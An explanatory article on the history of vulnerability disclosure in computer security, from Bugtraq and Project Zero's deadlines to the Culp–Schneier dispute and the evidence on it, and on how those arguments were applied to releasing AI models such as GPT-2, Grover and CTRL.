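# The full-disclosure debate in computer security and its use in arguments about AI

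## How did security researchers come to publish software flaws, and where did the 90-day deadline come from?

Full disclosure, in computer security, means publishing the details of a software flaw to everyone. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have argued about whether to publish flaws at all, how long to wait for a repair, and how much to reveal. Advocates of full disclosure say it pushes software companies to repair their products and lets users protect themselves, while opponents say it helps attackers. The best-known statements of the two positions date from 2001, when the security writer Bruce Schneier argued for full disclosure and Scott Culp of Microsoft argued against it. Writers on artificial intelligence have since cited this history, some to support releasing AI research and models openly, others to warn against borrowing another field's rules.

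### The terms, and an invented flaw

Suppose a company sells a photo viewer that displays the caption stored inside each picture file. The programmers set aside memory for 100 characters but forgot to check the caption's length, so a longer caption overwrites whatever is stored next to it. A researcher notices that a carefully built caption can make the computer run commands its writer chooses.

The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system should prevent. A picture file with a caption of that kind is an *exploit*, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. When the company ships a new version with the check added, it issues a *patch*, a software change that removes a vulnerability. The patch protects only users who install it. It also reveals the vulnerability, because anyone can compare the new version with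 the old one and spot the added check.

The researcher has to decide whom to tell. Keeping the details from the public is *bug secrecy*, which in the strict sense lasts indefinitely. Posting everything, including the picture file, on the day she finds the flaw, without waiting for a patch, is *full disclosure* in the strict sense. Telling the company (the "vendor") first and publishing later is *coordinated disclosure*. Many people call this "responsible disclosure", a name critics dislike because it implies that everyone else is irresponsible. Much of the argument since has been about how long to wait before publishing and who decides.

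### Before Bugtraq

In the early 1990s, a researcher who found a flaw would have written to the vendor or to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), founded at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. CERT passed reports on to vendors and published an advisory only once a fix existed, and even then gave little detail. In *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman, two historians of hacking, describe how an intermediary reviewed each report, sometimes removed information, and made it vague.

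For the photo viewer, this would have meant keeping the flaw secret until the vendor chose to fix it. The vendor had little reason to hurry, because repairs cost money and customers could not complain about a flaw they had not heard of. The arrangement was safe only if no attacker found the flaw in the meantime, and neither CERT nor the vendor could check whether one had.

### Bugtraq

Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list on 5 November 1993 so that anyone could post a vulnerability and discuss what to do about it. At first it had no moderator. According to Goerzen and Coleman, the first archived message had the name of a recent CERT advisory as its subject line, and a mathematician at the University of Florida replied with thanks for getting the information "without a bunch of legal noise". Staff at NASA and the research organisation MITRE posted to the list, as did hackers with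 no institutional affiliation.

In *BUGTRAQ IS BACK* (1996), aleph1 reprinted the Bugtraq list's charter in full. It said the list was for detailed discussion of security holes, and how to exploit them, in Unix, the family of operating systems then common on servers. Members could post exploit programs and scripts as well as patches and workarounds. The charter also disclaimed any interest in breaking into systems and made members responsible for their own words.

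Chasin began to moderate the list on 5 June 1995, complaining of noise. Moderation later had other purposes too, such as keeping out stolen credit card numbers and exploit code with hidden malicious functions. Elias Levy, who wrote as Aleph One, took over from Chasin on 14 May 1996, at first as a stand-in, and stayed until October 2001. On 6 May 1997, Aleph One (1997) told subscribers in *Administratrivia* that the list had ten thousand of them. Two years later, Aleph One (1999) announced in *Administrivia* that the list would move to SecurityFocus, a new company that would also run a free vulnerability database built partly from five years of Bugtraq posts.

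Levy defended the policy on practical grounds, in a series of questions to his critics that InternetNews' *Will Symantec Keep SecurityFocus’ Disclosure Policy?* quotes at length. He asked how, without details, anyone but the vendor could build a countermeasure, how the makers of scanners and intrusion alarms could update their products to recognise an attack, and how users could test whether a patch worked, given that some vendors needed several attempts. In response to the compromise of giving details only to qualified experts, he asked who would decide who qualified, and what would happen to free security tools whose makers belonged to no approved group. He also asked what to do about vendors that refused to cooperate or no longer existed.

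The other argument for Bugtraq was that publishing flaws put pressure on companies to fix them, and Microsoft is the standard example. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrator access to a Windows NT machine copy out its scrambled passwords. Most of the security community thought this exposed a flaw, but Microsoft denied that it was one. Hackers criticized the company at conferences and on mailing lists for years. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company began hiring some of its former critics. Goerzen and Coleman, who interviewed people on the hackers' side, credit the campaign with much of that change. It can't have been the only cause, since self-spreading attack programs had done great damage to Windows systems in the year before Gates's declaration.

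Symantec, a maker of antivirus software, bought SecurityFocus in 2002 for $75 million. Some subscribers expected it to restrict the Bugtraq mailing list, because Symantec's own policy was to withhold detailed exploit code and give users 30 days to apply a patch. Symantec promised not to change Bugtraq's policy. The list eventually stopped because of neglect. The blogger jericho noted in *Saving Bugtraq* that the moderators approved nothing after July 2019, while SecurityFocus passed from Symantec to Broadcom and then to Accenture. On 15 January 2021 SecurityFocus sent what it called the final message, *BugTraq Shutdown* (2021), and said the archive would close at the end of the month.

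Within days the administrators reversed themselves in a message headed "On Second Thought…", and Accenture promised to keep the list running, but the revival did not last. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* dates the end of the old list to 2021 and describes a hiatus of several years before the security researcher Jonathan Brossard relaunched it. Bugtraq (2026) announced the relaunch on 7 August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. It describes the new list as independent, with no paywall, and calls for volunteer moderators.

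### The Full-Disclosure list

By 2002 some Bugtraq members thought its moderators were filtering posts as CERT had. On 9 July that year, Len Rose announced an alternative list called Full-Disclosure, which he and John Cartwright ran with much lighter moderation. Part of its appeal was speed, and the *Security Mailing List Archive* at SecLists.Org still describes it as a list where new vulnerabilities could appear hours or days before they cleared Bugtraq's moderation queue.

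The Symantec sale probably did not cause the new list, though a common account says it did. Symantec announced the purchase on a Wednesday in July, apparently the 17th, about a week after Rose's message. Rumours of a sale may have circulated earlier, so the dates don't settle the matter completely, but the early posts also point to a different grievance. On 11 July Hallacy (2002), in *Announcing new security mailing list*, complained that Bugtraq's moderator had refused his post without explanation, and called this censorship "based on a single persons feelings". Another participant in the thread referred to moderators who held posts back in order to warn a vendor. The sale did lead to a different list, which Virus Bulletin's *Bugs galore* (2002) names as Bugdev, hosted by a company called AVET. People may later have confused the two lists.

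Cartwright closed Full-Disclosure on 19 March 2014, after more than 91,500 posts. In his farewell, quoted by Threatpost, he blamed the legal climate and a security trade that "should never have become an industry". Asked privately, he gave a more personal reason, which *The Death and Re-birth of the Full-Disclosure Mail List* (jerichoattrition, 2014) summarized as the emotional wear of running the list. Less than a week later Gordon Lyon, who wrote the network scanner Nmap and goes by Fyodor, opened a successor. In *Full Disclosure Mailing List* (Fyodor, 2014), he rejected the view that researchers could simply post links on Twitter. Subscribers to the old list had to sign up again. The new list was still receiving vulnerability reports in November 2026, including one for a firewall product whose vendor disputed the flaw.

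### Project Zero and the ninety days

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for vulnerabilities in important software, whoever makes it. Its members were already frustrated by how long vendors took to fix flaws. Google's researchers had practised coordinated disclosure for over a decade, letting vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took more than six months (Project Zero 2019), and some reports never led to a fix. Delay is more harmful when attackers also know of the flaw, and the team kept coming across flaws that attackers had already found and used. Security researchers call this kind of independent discovery a bug collision.

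So Project Zero fixed the date in advance. It sent the vendor a full technical report and published the details after 90 days, or earlier if the vendor shipped a patch. The 90 days was an estimate of what vendors could manage if pushed, not a calculated figure. Google (2015) compared it with other organisations' deadlines: 45 days at CERT, which by then no longer waited indefinitely for vendors, 90 at Yahoo, and 120 at the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys vulnerability reports. Google called its own deadline "middle-of-the-road" and reasonable for the industry at the time.

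The 90-day deadline policy first changed in February 2015, after vendors complained about narrowly missing deadlines. One vendor's monthly patch release was scheduled for two days after its deadline. Under the new policy, a vendor could ask for up to 14 extra days if it committed to releasing the patch in that time.

Google gives vendors only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, because attackers can compromise more devices each day it stays secret. It concedes that a week may be too short to write a patch, but argues that a vendor can at least publish advice in that time, such as switching off the affected service. Extensions to the standard 90-day deadline are rare. Project Zero counts ten in 2,103 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processor chips.

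The next two changes concerned what happens after a vendor has produced a patch. Under the original rule, if a vendor patched a flaw early, Project Zero published the details soon afterward, when many users had yet to install the patch. Willis (2020) announced that Project Zero would instead wait the full 90 days, however early the patch came. This was meant to encourage vendors to patch sooner, since doing so would give their users more time to update before the details came out. The team also hoped for more careful repairs, because some vendors had been blocking only the attack described in the report without fixing its cause.

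After a year, Willis (2021) reported that the incentive had not significantly changed how quickly vendors produced patches, and vendors still objected that details came out before most users had updated. Project Zero therefore separated the time for producing a patch from the time for installing it. Under this "90+30" rule, a vendor had 90 days to ship a patch, and if it met that deadline, the details stayed private for 30 days after the patch. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, the vendor had to ship a patch within seven days to get the same 30-day delay.

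Suppose the researcher with the photo viewer had worked at Project Zero. The date on which her report became public would have depended on the year:

| Rule in force | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 100, with extra time granted | No patch and no extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | From day 47, at the researcher's discretion | Some time after day 100 | Day 90 |
| 2020 | Day 90 | Day 100 | Day 90 |
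| 2021 to November 2026 | Day 77 | Day 120 | Day 90 |

Willis admitted that the 2021 rule was a small step back from rapid publication and would hinder defenders who use the details to test patches and write detection rules. He planned to offset this by shortening both periods, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but "90+30" stayed in place for more than five years.

### How many flaws do vendors fix in time?

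By Project Zero's count, vendors have fixed most flaws within the 90-day deadline. Google said in February 2015 that vendors had met it for 85% of 154 repaired flaws, and for 95% of the 73 flaws that were both reported and repaired after 1 October 2014. The second figure is higher partly because only about four and a half months had passed since October, so it could not yet include the slowest repairs.

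The longer record is more reliable. By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had 1,927 reports from the period in which vendors could ask for extra time. Vendors had fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the following 14 days, while 60 became public without a patch. Project Zero counts both groups of fixes as meeting the deadline, for a rate of 96.9%. Without the 14-day extension, the rate is about 85%.

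Some vendors patched flaws much faster than others. Schoen (2022) found that flaws reported between 2019 and 2021 and since fixed took an average of 61 days from report to patch. The average was 25 days for Linux, 44 for Google, 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft, which released most of its patches monthly. Across all vendors, the average fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021.

The deadline probably caused a good part of this speedup, since fixes in the earlier decade dragged on past six months. But the evidence comes from Project Zero itself, and there is no control group. Schoen warned that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports as a special case, because the threat of publication is real and the reports are reliable. Project Zero also accepts that some vendors have moved its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline. Where that happens, other flaws are fixed later, and the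 figures overstate the gain to users.

When a vendor misses the deadline, the flaw is published unpatched, which could help attackers. Project Zero argues that this has almost no effect on what attackers can do in the short term. It reasons that modern attacks usually combine several flaws, that the team typically publishes only one of them, and that anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have found a substitute. A patch also tends to follow soon after a missed deadline. The argument is plausible for hardened targets such as phones and browsers, but weaker for a flaw like the one in the photo viewer, where a single file is enough for an attack. Project Zero itself says that opportunistic attackers wait for disclosed flaws that take little extra work.

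### The 2025 trial

A vendor's patch sometimes takes months to reach users. The maker of a graphics chip, for example, may fix its driver and send the fix to phone manufacturers, who then take months to build it into an update. In July 2025 Willis called this delay the "upstream patch gap" and announced a trial to shorten it. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero would publish the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days ran out. It would withhold all technical details, so that companies further down the chain would know to ask about a coming fix while attackers learned very little.

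Schneier had argued for disclosure for decades. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), he welcomed the added pressure on vendors but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. His larger objection was that Google "is not a neutral vulnerability hunting party", since it gains whenever its findings lower confidence in a competitor's product.

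Google's own products appear in Project Zero's public tables, often to its embarrassment. In the list for 2025, three flaws in BigWave, a Google component, took about 200 days to fix. On 3 November 2026, the list of overdue flaws had six entries, five of them in Google's Android and Pixel products. So the team seems to hold Google to the same deadline as other companies. But the team also chooses which products to examine, and the tables can't show whether it does so neutrally.

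The Project Zero table for 2026 also shows how the trial works. On 30 October 2026 the team reported nine flaws to Apple, several of them in the company's image frameworks, the shared code that programs use to handle pictures. By 3 November the public could see the product, the date of each report and the deadline of 28 January 2027, but no description of the flaws. Under "90+30", if Apple had released a patch on 16 December (day 47), the team would have published the details on 15 January. A patch on 21 January (day 83) would have moved publication to 20 February. If Project Zero had granted extra time, Apple could have released the patch as late as 11 February, and the details would have followed on 27 February.

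On 13 November, two weeks after those reports, Silvanovich (2026) replaced "90+30" with publication on day 90, whether or not the flaw has been patched, arguing in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI had made the old timetable too slow. She does not say which rule covers reports already filed. If the new one does, the details of all nine flaws will be published on 28 January, even if Apple has not patched them.

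## What did Scott Culp and Bruce Schneier disagree about in 2001, and what does later evidence show?

Project Zero's deadline makes sense only if the threat of publication protects users more than publication helps attackers. In October 2001, Scott Culp, who managed the Microsoft Security Response Center, doubted that it does. Over the previous year, five worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) had attacked networks worldwide. Culp put the damage at billions of dollars and argued that security researchers had helped the people who wrote the worms. Bruce Schneier replied in November. Both men relied on factual claims that hardly anyone had yet measured.

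### Culp's case against "information anarchy"

Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, conceded that nobody could have written the worms if Windows, Linux and Solaris had contained no flaws. But he argued that complex software always contains flaws, so how people handle the ones they find matters even more. He used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for an attack without regard to how others might use them.

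Culp cited the Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda worms as evidence. Each attacked a flaw for which someone had already published instructions, and each used the published technique, in some cases with the same file names and identical code. The copying makes it hard to deny that publication helped, but it doesn't prove that the worms would never have appeared otherwise, and Culp didn't claim that. He expected skilled people to keep writing worms, and wanted to stop making it easy for novices.

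Culp then disputed the benefits that advocates claimed for publishing. He wrote that administrators don't have to know how an attack works to apply a fix, just as nobody has to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin. He also argued that publication had not frightened users into protecting themselves, since patches for the flaws had existed for as much as a year before the worms struck and few people had installed them. On the claim that publication puts pressure on vendors, he warned that if openly addressing flaws always led to attacks, vendors would have to "find other ways to protect their customers", but he did not say what those ways were.

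Culp accepted public announcements of flaws but opposed publishing instructions for exploiting them. Under his rules, the researcher with the photo viewer would tell the company and work with it until a patch was ready. She could then announce that the viewer had a flaw, that a malicious picture could take over a computer, and that users should install the new version. She would not post the picture file or explain how to build the caption. Culp also approved of tools that test for a flaw, provided that only a legitimate administrator could use them.

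In November Microsoft announced a coalition with BindView, Foundstone, Guardent, @stake and Internet Security Systems to put these ideas into practice. According to Richard Forno's article in The Register, *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability*, members would keep the details of a flaw among themselves for a grace period, though they could share them with law enforcement, and would try to restrict their tools to lawful uses. The grace period ran for 30 days after the patch, and members could then publish more. Project Zero adopted the same 30-day period two decades later, but combined it with a deadline for the vendor, which Microsoft's plan lacked.

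Elias Levy, who had just left Bugtraq, likened the plan to an "Information Cartel". Jericho (2001), in *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue*, asked what users should do if attackers began exploiting a flaw during the wait. He also compared two repairs. After the researcher Marc Slemko published a hole in Passport, Microsoft's sign-on service, the company fixed it in two days. Microsoft had ten weeks to prepare a patch for another flaw, and that patch crashed some customers' machines. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Passport ran on Microsoft's own servers, so the company could switch it off and repair it without waiting for customers to install a patch.

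### Schneier's reply

Schneier replied in *Crypto-Gram Newsletter* (2001) by pointing to CERT's long waits for vendors. Some vendors had threatened researchers who wanted to publish, and many flaws had gone unfixed for years. He also objected that Culp's side assumed the researcher was always the first to find a flaw, when attackers had sometimes already known about it for months or years.

Schneier thought the details mattered because vendors often denied problems. A vendor could say the flaw wasn't real if a researcher published only a vague statement, or call it theoretical if she published a technical description without code. Working demonstration code made the flaw hard to deny, and also let people check whether the patch worked. Culp had compared publishing such details to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier replied that there actually was a fire.

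Schneier later found an example outside computing. A researcher named Blaze had published a way to make a master key for many common lock systems, and locksmiths were furious. Schneier wrote in *Locks and Full Disclosure* (2003) that locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century, but customers had not, so they kept buying vulnerable locks even though resistant designs existed.

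Still, the two men agreed on a good deal. Schneier favoured warning the vendor a few weeks before a fixed publication date. He thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to hand out easy-to-use attack tools. He also opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control, where an attack would do serious harm.

Culp and Schneier disagreed mainly about what should happen when a vendor fails to produce a patch. Culp wanted publication to wait for the patch, which let the vendor control the date, and he made no provision for a vendor that never finished. Schneier wanted publication after a set time, whether or not a patch was ready. He also wanted demonstration code published, which Culp opposed. Schneier distinguished demonstrations from attack tools but admitted that the line is hard to draw. L0phtCrack, for example, a hackers' program for breaking weak passwords,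 later went on sale as a tool for administrators. The Register's *MS says stop discussing hack exploits* took a position between them, opposing the publication of exploit code but supporting the publication of details, which can help users reduce their risk before a patch arrives.

### The 2007 essays

Schneier's position had hardened by January 2007, when he called full disclosure the only reason vendors routinely patch in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He argued that a flaw mostly harms the vendor's customers, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem, and researchers have to make that problem worse before the vendor will spend money on it. He accepted that giving vendors a head start had become normal and was a good idea, but only "as long as full disclosure is the threat".

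Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer, had opposed full disclosure since the mid-1990s. In *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game* (2007), he argued that more than ten years of disclosure had failed to make software safer, since the rate of new vulnerabilities looked roughly constant. He wrote that disclosure had instead produced free advertising for security firms and a grey market in exploits, though he conceded that Microsoft and Oracle had spent huge sums on security.

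Ranum's constant rate is weak evidence, because the number of reported flaws depends on how hard people look and how much software exists, and both grew over that decade. But he was right to ask for results, and Schneier's essay offered history and economic reasoning rather than measurements.

### The window of exposure

Schneier graphed the danger from a flaw against time and called the area under the line the *window of exposure*. Both sides want to make that area as small as possible. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes an automatic attack tool, and falls after a patch, though never to zero.

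Some invented numbers show how the choice works. Suppose the flaw in the photo viewer carries 1 unit of danger a day while it is secret, because a few attackers may know of it, and that the danger lasts a year if nobody publishes. The total is 365. Now suppose the researcher publishes on day 90, when a patch is ready. The danger up to then comes to 90 units, and afterwards it runs at 10 a day until users patch:

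| Policy | Calculation | Total danger |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy for a year | 365 × 1 | 365 |
| Publication on day 90, users patch in 20 days | 90 + 20 × 10 | 290 |
| Publication on day 90, users patch in 27.5 days | 90 + 27.5 × 10 | 365 |
| Publication on day 90, users patch in 40 days | 90 + 40 × 10 | 490 |

Publication is safer than secrecy if users patch in under 27.5 days. This break-even time is *s*(*T* − *D*)/*p*, where *s* is the daily danger under secrecy, *T* the day on which that danger would end, *D* the day of publication and *p* the daily danger after publication. Schneier in effect thought that *s* was substantial and *T* very late. Culp thought that *p* was large and that users patched slowly. The break-even time falls to 5.5 days if attackers rarely know of secret flaws, so that *s* is only 0.2, or rises to about 100 days if the vendor would have left the flaw open for three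 years.

The calculation covers a single flaw, so it leaves out how publication affects the vendor's handling of the next one, which was Schneier's main point. It also leaves out what other researchers learn from publication. And it overstates the benefit of secrecy, because the vendor's eventual patch would itself reveal the flaw and take time to reach users.

The danger doesn't stay constant after publication either. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, cites work by Browne and colleagues, who found that total exploitation grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. On that pattern, a delay of 40 days instead of 20 would raise the harm after publication by about 41%, whereas the table shows it doubling.

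### Does publication make vendors faster?

The best-known test is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora and three colleagues. They followed flaws from the early 2000s, some public and some known only to the vendor, and estimated the chance that a patch would appear on a given day. Disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times.

A simple plot of the data does not show that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted how long each group of flaws stayed unpatched and contrasted the result with that popular belief. But the plot compares flaws of different kinds. If vendors patch the most serious flaws faster, and researchers tend to report those privately, private reports will appear to bring faster patches for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Arora's team adjusted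 for severity and for differences between vendors. But nobody assigned flaws to publication at random, and some people may have published because they knew a patch was close, which would exaggerate the measured effect of publication.

Vendors could be slow to fix flaws that were kept secret. In August 2006 the Zero Day Initiative published its queue of unpatched reports. According to CERIAS's *The Vulnerability Protection Racket*, 61 flaws in products from Microsoft, Apple, Oracle and others had been waiting an average of 122 days, and 56 of them were of high severity. That average overstates the typical delay, since flaws that vendors fix quickly soon leave the queue, but the 61 flaws were still unpatched, so their full waits would be longer.

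Schneier was probably right in 2001 that publication speeds up repairs, but his 2007 claim that nothing else does was too strong. David LeBlanc of Microsoft wrote in *Attackers, Vuln Finders and Exploits* that he had seen the company fix flaws that nobody outside it knew about. Microsoft had an interest in that claim, but he also pointed to the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, who routinely fix bugs whether or not anyone has shown them to be dangerous.

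Much less evidence supports the larger hope that embarrassment makes vendors write safer software in the first place. Rescorla found no good data for it in 2005, and some anecdotes against it. Microsoft's change of direction in 2002 is at best partial evidence for it.

### How often do attackers already know?

In 2001 Schneier said that attackers *sometimes* know of a flaw first, which is true. In 2003 he wrote that any flaw is already common knowledge among hackers by the time the press announces it. Two studies from 2017, one of which he co-wrote, suggest that the later claim is wrong for most flaws.

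In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), RAND Corporation researchers Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, using the records of a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits for them. They checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than 18 months.

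In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined the bug records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate. They had given higher rates for the browsers in the paper's first version, but lowered them after finding that many of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice.

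| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207 exploits, about 127 with reliable dates | 2,679 reports, nearly all of high or critical severity |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider finds the flaw and it becomes public | A second party reports it, usually before the patch |
| Rate after about 90 days | Under 1% | 9.5% (Chrome), 20.2% (Android) |
| Rate after a year | 5.7% | 10.8% (Chrome), 21.9% (Android) |

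The gap is wide, but the two teams studied different things. The private group kept flaws that were useful for breaking into systems, and these may be harder to find than the average reported bug. About 60% of them were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's. Herr's team studied open-source products whose makers pay for reports, so many people were searching the same code. An earlier study by Andy Ozment is closer to the 2001 dispute. He examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that the company credited more than one discoverer for 7 or 8% of flaws.

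None of these studies measures how often criminals or spies secretly hold a flaw that a researcher then finds. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND figures, which count only flaws that became public. Herr's team likewise could not count people who never report what they find, and thought their figures were probably too low. Their records did not show that two parties had found Heartbleed, a notorious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other, because the OpenSSL project credited only one. Researchers also read each other's work and look in the same places, which biases the figures upward.

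Even at the highest of these rates, about four in five flaws had only one known finder. That favours Culp, because publishing a typical flaw probably does tell most attackers something new. But in a large product, even a low rate means that many flaws are found more than once. Android had 287 recorded flaws of high or critical severity in 2016, and at a rate of 21.9%, someone else would have found about 63 of them. No one can tell in advance which ones, so a vendor that delays repairing any of the 287 risks leaving open a flaw that someone else has found.

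### Do users need the details, and do they patch?

Culp was right that publication does not reliably get users to install patches. The five worms he cited had already shown this, and Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure* reports a similar result from 473 exploited flaws. When exploit code came out before a patch, attackers gained an average head start of 47 days, and companies were no quicker to fix the problem. Kenna sells software for managing vulnerabilities. Its sample contains only flaws that attackers exploited, so it can't show how often published exploit code does no harm.

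Culp's claim that administrators never need the details is much weaker, because it assumes that a good patch exists. When Code Red was spreading, the security firm eEye published a technical account of the flaw, and Forno says many administrators used it to watch for attacks and protect their networks before official bodies had responded. Critics accused eEye of helping attackers, and the account may have helped both groups. Details also matter when a patch is faulty, as Microsoft's sometimes were that autumn.

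Withholding demonstration code does delay attackers. In the RAND data, skilled developers who already had an exploitable flaw took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. That delay helps users who patch within three weeks, but it would have made little difference to the people who, by Culp's account, had ignored a patch for a year.

### Swire's model

In 2004 the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why experts in different fields give opposite advice about secrecy. Computer scientists say "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire argued that both groups are right about their own fields. Disclosure improves security when it helps defenders more than attackers, and which side it helps more depends on the kind of attack.

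A pit hidden under leaves works well against the first attacker, who has no chance to practise, but badly against the tenth if the first nine have shared what they learned. According to Swire, secrecy helps more when a hidden defence is likely to stop the first attack, when attacks are few, when attackers can't learn from their failures or tell each other what they learned, and when defenders can change the defence between attacks. Widely used software falls short on most of these conditions. Anyone can install a photo viewer at home, attack it thousands of times without risk, and post the results.

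The model also helps explain the exception Schneier made for air traffic control. An attacker can't buy a copy of the whole system to practise on, and may get only one attempt. The operators can't act quickly on published information, so disclosure helps them less than it would help the makers of a browser.

The RAND figures fit Swire's view of software less well. The average exploit in that collection lasted nearly seven years, but secret flaws should not last long if attackers can test a product endlessly and share what they find. Finding flaws took skill and time, and there were far more flaws than people able to find them.

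## Should AI research and models be published the way software flaws are?

### The GPT-2 dispute

On 14 February 2019 the research company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. AI researchers usually published their trained models, but OpenAI held this one back, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

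A trained model consists mostly of *weights*, or parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them. In February 2019 OpenAI released a technical paper and a version with 117 million weights, but not the full model, its training code or its data. It released a version with about 350 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company weighed the risks and benefits of releasing a larger version between these steps. OpenAI called this process *staged release*.

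A security researcher delays publication so that a vendor can write a patch. With GPT-2, nobody could write a patch that would stop readers from believing a well-written fake. OpenAI delayed releasing the full model in the vaguer hope that other researchers would use the time to discuss publication rules and prepare for such models.

The next day Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, found arguments in security for both sides. He likened a sudden release to a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw before defenders have any warning. But he estimated that another organisation could reproduce the model for about $100,000, though it would probably need at least a couple of months. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, but many of the people trying to resist it could not. He did not know whether OpenAI should release the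 model.

Three other teams soon used security arguments for fuller or faster release. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, to study how to detect them. They published the code and the smaller versions, gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied, and published it some months later. Rowan Zellers, one of Grover's makers, defended the release in *Why We Released Grover*, an article in The Gradient. He argued that security researchers learn to defend systems by studying attacks, and that Grover was a strong detector, able to tell its own articles from human ones 92 to 97% of the time. The largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so he thought a serious propagandist would probably build something bigger anyway. He also thought existing models were too weak and too hard to steer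 to do much damage.

In September the software company Salesforce released all its trained versions of a model called CTRL. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had earlier criticized OpenAI, saying such models were not dangerous. He now accepted that they were, and argued in Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* that researchers therefore needed access to them, as they do in information security. According to *CTRL* (2019), the team tried to anticipate malicious uses before release, published a code of conduct and asked users to report what they were doing with the model, but these steps could not stop a user who ignored them.

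Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had meanwhile built and published their own copy of the full GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that many others could therefore do the same, and that OpenAI's delay protected nobody.

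The copy shows that the delay was fragile. The students cited the ease of copying as a reason to release more, but Grover's release had made their copy easier to build. They had adapted Grover's published code and reused most of its settings, and Google had paid for the computing.

### What happened next

OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while admitting that it could not see every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible by retraining GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

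*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, 2026) says the alarms over GPT-2 and GPT-4 "came and went", but acknowledges that people now use open image models to make fake pictures of others without their consent. The apparent lack of harm from GPT-2 doesn't settle who was right in 2019, because if the model was too weak to be much use to propagandists, as Zellers thought, neither a delay nor an immediate release would have made much difference.

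Developers have mostly either kept their strongest models on their own servers or released all the weights at once, rather than releasing models in steps of increasing size. Interconnects estimates that open models reproduce a given ability 6 to 18 months after closed ones have it. That is similar to the nine months OpenAI spent releasing GPT-2, but the gap now comes from differences in money and skill, and no one has promised to maintain it.

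### Who gains more from publication?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security. Like Swire, they asked whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more, and they broke the question into factors that researchers can examine for any finding. In one of their examples of fraud, criminals telephoned a company using an artificial copy of its chief executive's voice. Suppose researchers have just invented the voice-copying method and must decide whether to publish it, like the researcher who found the flaw in the photo viewer.

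The effect of publishing depends heavily on *independent discovery*, meaning whether attackers or defenders would find the same thing themselves. A skilled attacker might well find the photo viewer's flaw by testing the program, and could pass it on to others, but telephone fraudsters are unlikely to invent voice cloning. Defenders may also make the discovery themselves, especially large technology companies with their own AI researchers, in which case they learn little from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that publishing does no harm because another team will soon publish the same thing. They argue that a researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to make.

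Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Most fraudsters can't use a technical paper on voice cloning, but they can use a finished program. Likewise, building an exploit from a description of the photo viewer's flaw takes skill, but almost anyone can send a ready-made picture file. Defensive tools can help attackers too. When Grover's developers discarded the articles their detector caught, they found that the remaining ones were harder to detect. A propagandist with the detector could therefore use it to choose which articles to publish.

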